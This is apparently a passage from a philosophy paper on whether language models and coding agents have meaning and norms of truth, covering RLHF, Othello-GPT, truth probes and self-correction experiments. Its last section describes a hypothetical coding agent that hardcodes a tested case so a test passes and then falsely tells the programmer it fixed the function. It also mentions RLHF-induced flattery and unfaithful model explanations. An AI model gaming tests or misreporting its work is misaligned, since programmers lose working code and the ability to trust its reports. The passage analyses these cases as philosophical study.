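Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people whose writing they learn from. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because other people told them about it. A model that learns from text adds another link to this chain of testimony.

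For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate ones. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success depends only on text. But raters in RLHF are often told to prefer truthful answers. If a state helps the model give true answers, training preserves it for that reason. Giving truthful answers then becomes one of the model's ultimate functions, and when the model says something false, it fails at that function and misrepresents the world. This can hold even if the model is often wrong, just as beavers' splashes can mean danger even if most are false alarms.

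This account gives bodies less importance than enactivists do. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Newer robots learn from successful and unsuccessful movements, and that training can give their states new functions.

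Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that RLHF connects a model to the world indirectly, through the raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the survival of frogs' fly detectors depended on the flies themselves, whereas what RLHF reinforces depends on the raters' opinions.

Suppose that raters judge answers to 100 questions and are mistaken about five of them. A state that tracks the truth leads to an approved answer 95 times, and a state that tracks what the raters believe does so 100 times. Training favours the second wherever the two differ. If we reply that the raters meant to reward truth, then their intentions determine the content, as the teacher's did in Dretske's early theory, and the model's states are no longer correct or incorrect in their own right.

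Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial reply. The raters mostly approved of true answers because those answers were true, so truth helps explain why the state survived, much as nourishment helps explain why the frog has its detector. The state's content could then be either "true" or "what raters believe", which leaves a dispute like the one between Millikan and Neander over the frog. The objection is weaker when no rater judges the output, as when a program runs a model's code and rewards the model only if the code works.

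According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, language models have only a derivative kind of reference. In Rhee's view, a word refers through a whole pattern of use, which includes drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and continuing a conversation. A model that can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas has picked up part of such a pattern from human writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the pattern comes from people, because they ask whether a model's states now have meaning without an interpreter, not how the states acquired it. As with Dennett's robot, "derivative" may describe only where the meaning came from.

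A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post about the paper raises the harder problem that engineers also tune ordinary feedback controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, so it is unclear why a tuned controller's settings shouldn't have content too. A teleosemanticist may have to either accept that some of a controller's states represent something very simple, such as a temperature, or require more for content than information and selection. Shea, for example, also requires that a system produce the same outcome in varied circumstances.

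### The denial

Barandiaran and Almendros apply Barandiaran's definition of an agent, which he uses for organisms, to language models. By that definition, a language model is not an individual, because its own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It is only partly a source of its interactions, because it does nothing until it receives text. They conclude that it is a linguistic automaton, something like a library that talks. It can take part in purposeful tasks, but the purpose comes from its users.

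Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that a model's states can be wrong without a reader to interpret them, so someone who accepts their argument could agree with much of this. A map can be wrong about a river without being an agent. The two papers conflict directly only if norms of representation require norms of agency, as Bickhard and many enactivists believe.

Mary Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson deny that language models know anything. Their example, which Rafiee and Sutton report, is a traffic light. A system may learn to predict that yellow follows green and red follows yellow, but it is only tracking a regularity. If the light breaks down, someone has to stop the traffic or find the fault. A system that can only continue a pattern can do neither, whereas an enactive system could intervene and explore.

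The system in the example only observes, but many language models now operate inside agents, programs that let them read files, run commands and see the results. These models can therefore intervene in at least some of the things they make predictions about.

### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that should return the median of a list. The agent edits the code, writes that the test should now pass, and runs the test. The test checks that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. The function returns 1 because it takes the middle item without sorting the list first. The agent reads the failure message, adds a sorting step and runs the test again, and it passes.

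In the notation used for interactivism, a is running the test and o is a pass. The set C(a, o) contains the states of the code and the computer in which running the test yields a pass. The code and the computer were not in one of those states, so the agent's prediction was false. This looks like system-detectable error, because the agent had stated its prediction in advance, received the actual result as text, and didn't need anyone to tell it that it was wrong.

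But the revision alone does not prove that the agent compared the result with its prediction. It might edit the code whenever the word "failed" appears, without using its prediction. The agent would then resemble the simple feedback loops that Bielecka and Miłkowski contrast with learning from mistakes.

A case in which the agent expects a failure would be more revealing. Programmers often write a test before the code it will check, and run it to make sure it fails. If it passes, something is wrong, and the test may be checking nothing. An agent that only reacts to the word "failed" would carry on, while one that compares results with its predictions should stop to investigate the unexpected pass. If an agent did this reliably, with unfamiliar tests and without being told to look for such cases, that would be good evidence that its predictions affect what it does.

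A failing test, like any failed interaction, does not show which presupposition was false. The code may be wrong, the test may be wrong, or the computer may lack a library that the code needs. The agent can tell these apart by running the test on an older version of the code, or by printing the list halfway through the function. So when the pattern breaks, the agent has other checks it can use, at least within the computer.

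Rafiee and Sutton say that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without outsourcing the evaluation to external signals. Taken literally, this is true of the coding agent, because the computer runs the test, not the model. But a frog also relies on something outside its brain to find out whether it has caught a fly. A reinforcement learner receives its reward from outside, yet Rafiee and Sutton say that it evaluates its own behaviour, and by the same standard the coding agent does too. Their claim fits a model that gets one chance to answer and has no tools.

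Whether it fits the agent depends partly on what the agent is. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has representational content in systems like this. It could be the language model, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, a planning component, or the loop of tool use over time. The choice affects what the agent has learned from its mistake, because the model's weights do not change when the test fails and the correction exists only in the transcript that the program feeds back to it. If the agent is only the model, it has learned nothing that lasts, but if it includes the transcript, it has learned something that it will lose when someone closes the session.

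### Whose standard is the test?

The programmer decided that the function should pass the test, but that didn't determine whether the agent's first version would pass. Even if all the agent's goals belong to someone else, its predictions could be true or false regardless of what anyone wants. The goal and the truth norm can therefore have different sources.

If the programmer mistyped the expected answer as 3, a correct function would fail the test. An agent that says the test must be wrong is applying another standard, the meaning of "median". It did not invent that standard either, but people don't invent it when they learn the word at school.

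Bickhard would still deny that the false prediction was an error for the agent, because the agent will go on existing in the same way whether or not the test passes. A company might withdraw a model that writes bad code, but the model does nothing to keep itself running that a failed test could impair. The coding agent therefore meets Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect its errors, but not his requirement for having norms, so on his account the first is not a reliable sign of the second.

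On a teleosemantic view, an agent's states can have functions even if the agent has no stake in what happens. Developers can train coding models on rewards from running tests, and if such training preserved states because they tracked what code would do, those states have the function of tracking it. When the agent wrongly predicted a pass, one of these states may have failed at its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model can acquire short-lived functions from the examples and instructions in its input, without any change to its weights. If they are right, the request to repair the code can help set a standard for what the model does next.

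### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that its internal states encoded the position of the pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in its vector space that corresponded to "mine", "yours" and "empty". When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" along these directions, the model began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to make its predictions.

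Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as evidence that pre-training alone can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world, at least in limited domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. In Othello, though, the list of moves fully determines the position. A computer can generate such a list without a board existing anywhere, and a model that predicts the text perfectly cannot be wrong about the board. Text does not determine most facts in this way, since any number of newspaper reports could agree that a bridge is open when it has collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can track what its text implies, but not that it can track whether the text is true.

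In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked more directly for a representation of truth in language models. They gave the models simple statements known to be true or false, such as that a city is in a certain country, and recorded the models' internal states. The states for true and false statements separated along a direction in the vector space. Shifting the states along that direction could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse.

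Sarma replies to work of this kind that representing a norm is not the same as having the capacity to enforce it. That seems right, since a model could have an internal state that marks a sentence as false and still produce the sentence. The experiment also shows that an internal state correlates with truth and affects what the model does, but it leaves open where the standard comes from. The state is wrong to mark a false sentence as true only if it is supposed to mark true ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière would look to the training history for what the state is supposed to do, which the experimenters' own labels cannot establish.

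Experiments suggest how much an external signal can help a model correct itself. Jie Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer school mathematics problems, look for mistakes and answer again. GPT-4, one of the best models of the time, got 95.5 per cent right at first, 91.5 per cent after one round of review and 89 per cent after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When the researchers used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising, its score rose to 97.5 per cent.

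This supports Rafiee and Sutton's claim for models of that period working without tools, but it is poor evidence about later models, whose developers have rewarded them for good chains of reasoning. The experiment also measures only how well a model can use whatever norms it has, not whether it has any. Similarly, someone who rereads an exam paper and changes right answers to wrong ones is bad at detecting errors, but the new answers are still errors.

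A model's written explanations don't reliably show what it has detected. Sarma cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who nudged models toward wrong answers, for example by saying that the user favoured one. The models often chose the suggested answer and gave plausible reasons for it without mentioning the suggestion. Likewise, a coding agent that writes "I see the mistake" may have revised its code for another reason. Experiments like the one with the unexpected pass are therefore better evidence of what the agent detected than its own account.

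### Passing the test without doing the job

Now suppose the coding agent leaves the faulty function as it is but adds a line that returns 2 whenever the list is 3, 1, 2. The test passes, but the function still gives wrong answers for most other lists. The same thing happens when RLHF makes a model flatter its users. The raters wanted helpful answers, but the reward depended on their approval, which flattery can also win.

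If the norms that apply to machines all come from designers and users, the agent has violated the programmer's norm, which was to repair the function. The test was only a way to check the repair. This view also explains why the programmer may share the blame for writing such a weak test.

Teleosemanticists have to know how the agent learned. If its training rewarded any code that passed the visible tests, and code with extra lines like this one often passed, then producing such lines helped the states behind them survive. In that case the agent has done what training selected it to do, as Layzell's radio circuits did. If training also used hidden tests that caught such tricks, it favoured states that led to working code, and the agent has failed to perform its function. So two agents could write the same line and only one of them would be malfunctioning. The developers' hopes don't affect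 either verdict, although they probably influenced which tests were used.

On the interactivist account, the agent may have made no mistake. It predicted that the test would pass, and the test passed. It would have been wrong only if it had also predicted that the function would work for other lists. An agent that compares outcomes with its predictions can detect only failures that contradict a prediction it made, so it could be excellent at detecting its own errors and still do this every time.

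Enactivists would deny that the agent has violated any norm of its own, since neither the trick nor an honest repair affects whether it continues to exist. Sarma would describe the trick as boundary trading, in which a system gives up something it should have treated as non-negotiable for a higher score. But Sarma holds that such a boundary cannot govern the agent, so the failure belongs to the people who relied on it.

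The agent may also tell the programmer, "I have fixed the function." This claim is false, even if training rewarded the trick and the agent was trying only to pass the test. The programmer can challenge it by showing that the function returns 9 instead of 5 for the list 5, 9, 4. The agent will probably apologise and add the missing sorting step. Whether it has taken responsibility for the claim, or has only produced the words that usually follow a complaint, depends on what else it does. It would be more like a participant in Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons if it also withdrew other claims that depended on the first, such as a note telling the programmer's colleagues that they could now rely on the function.
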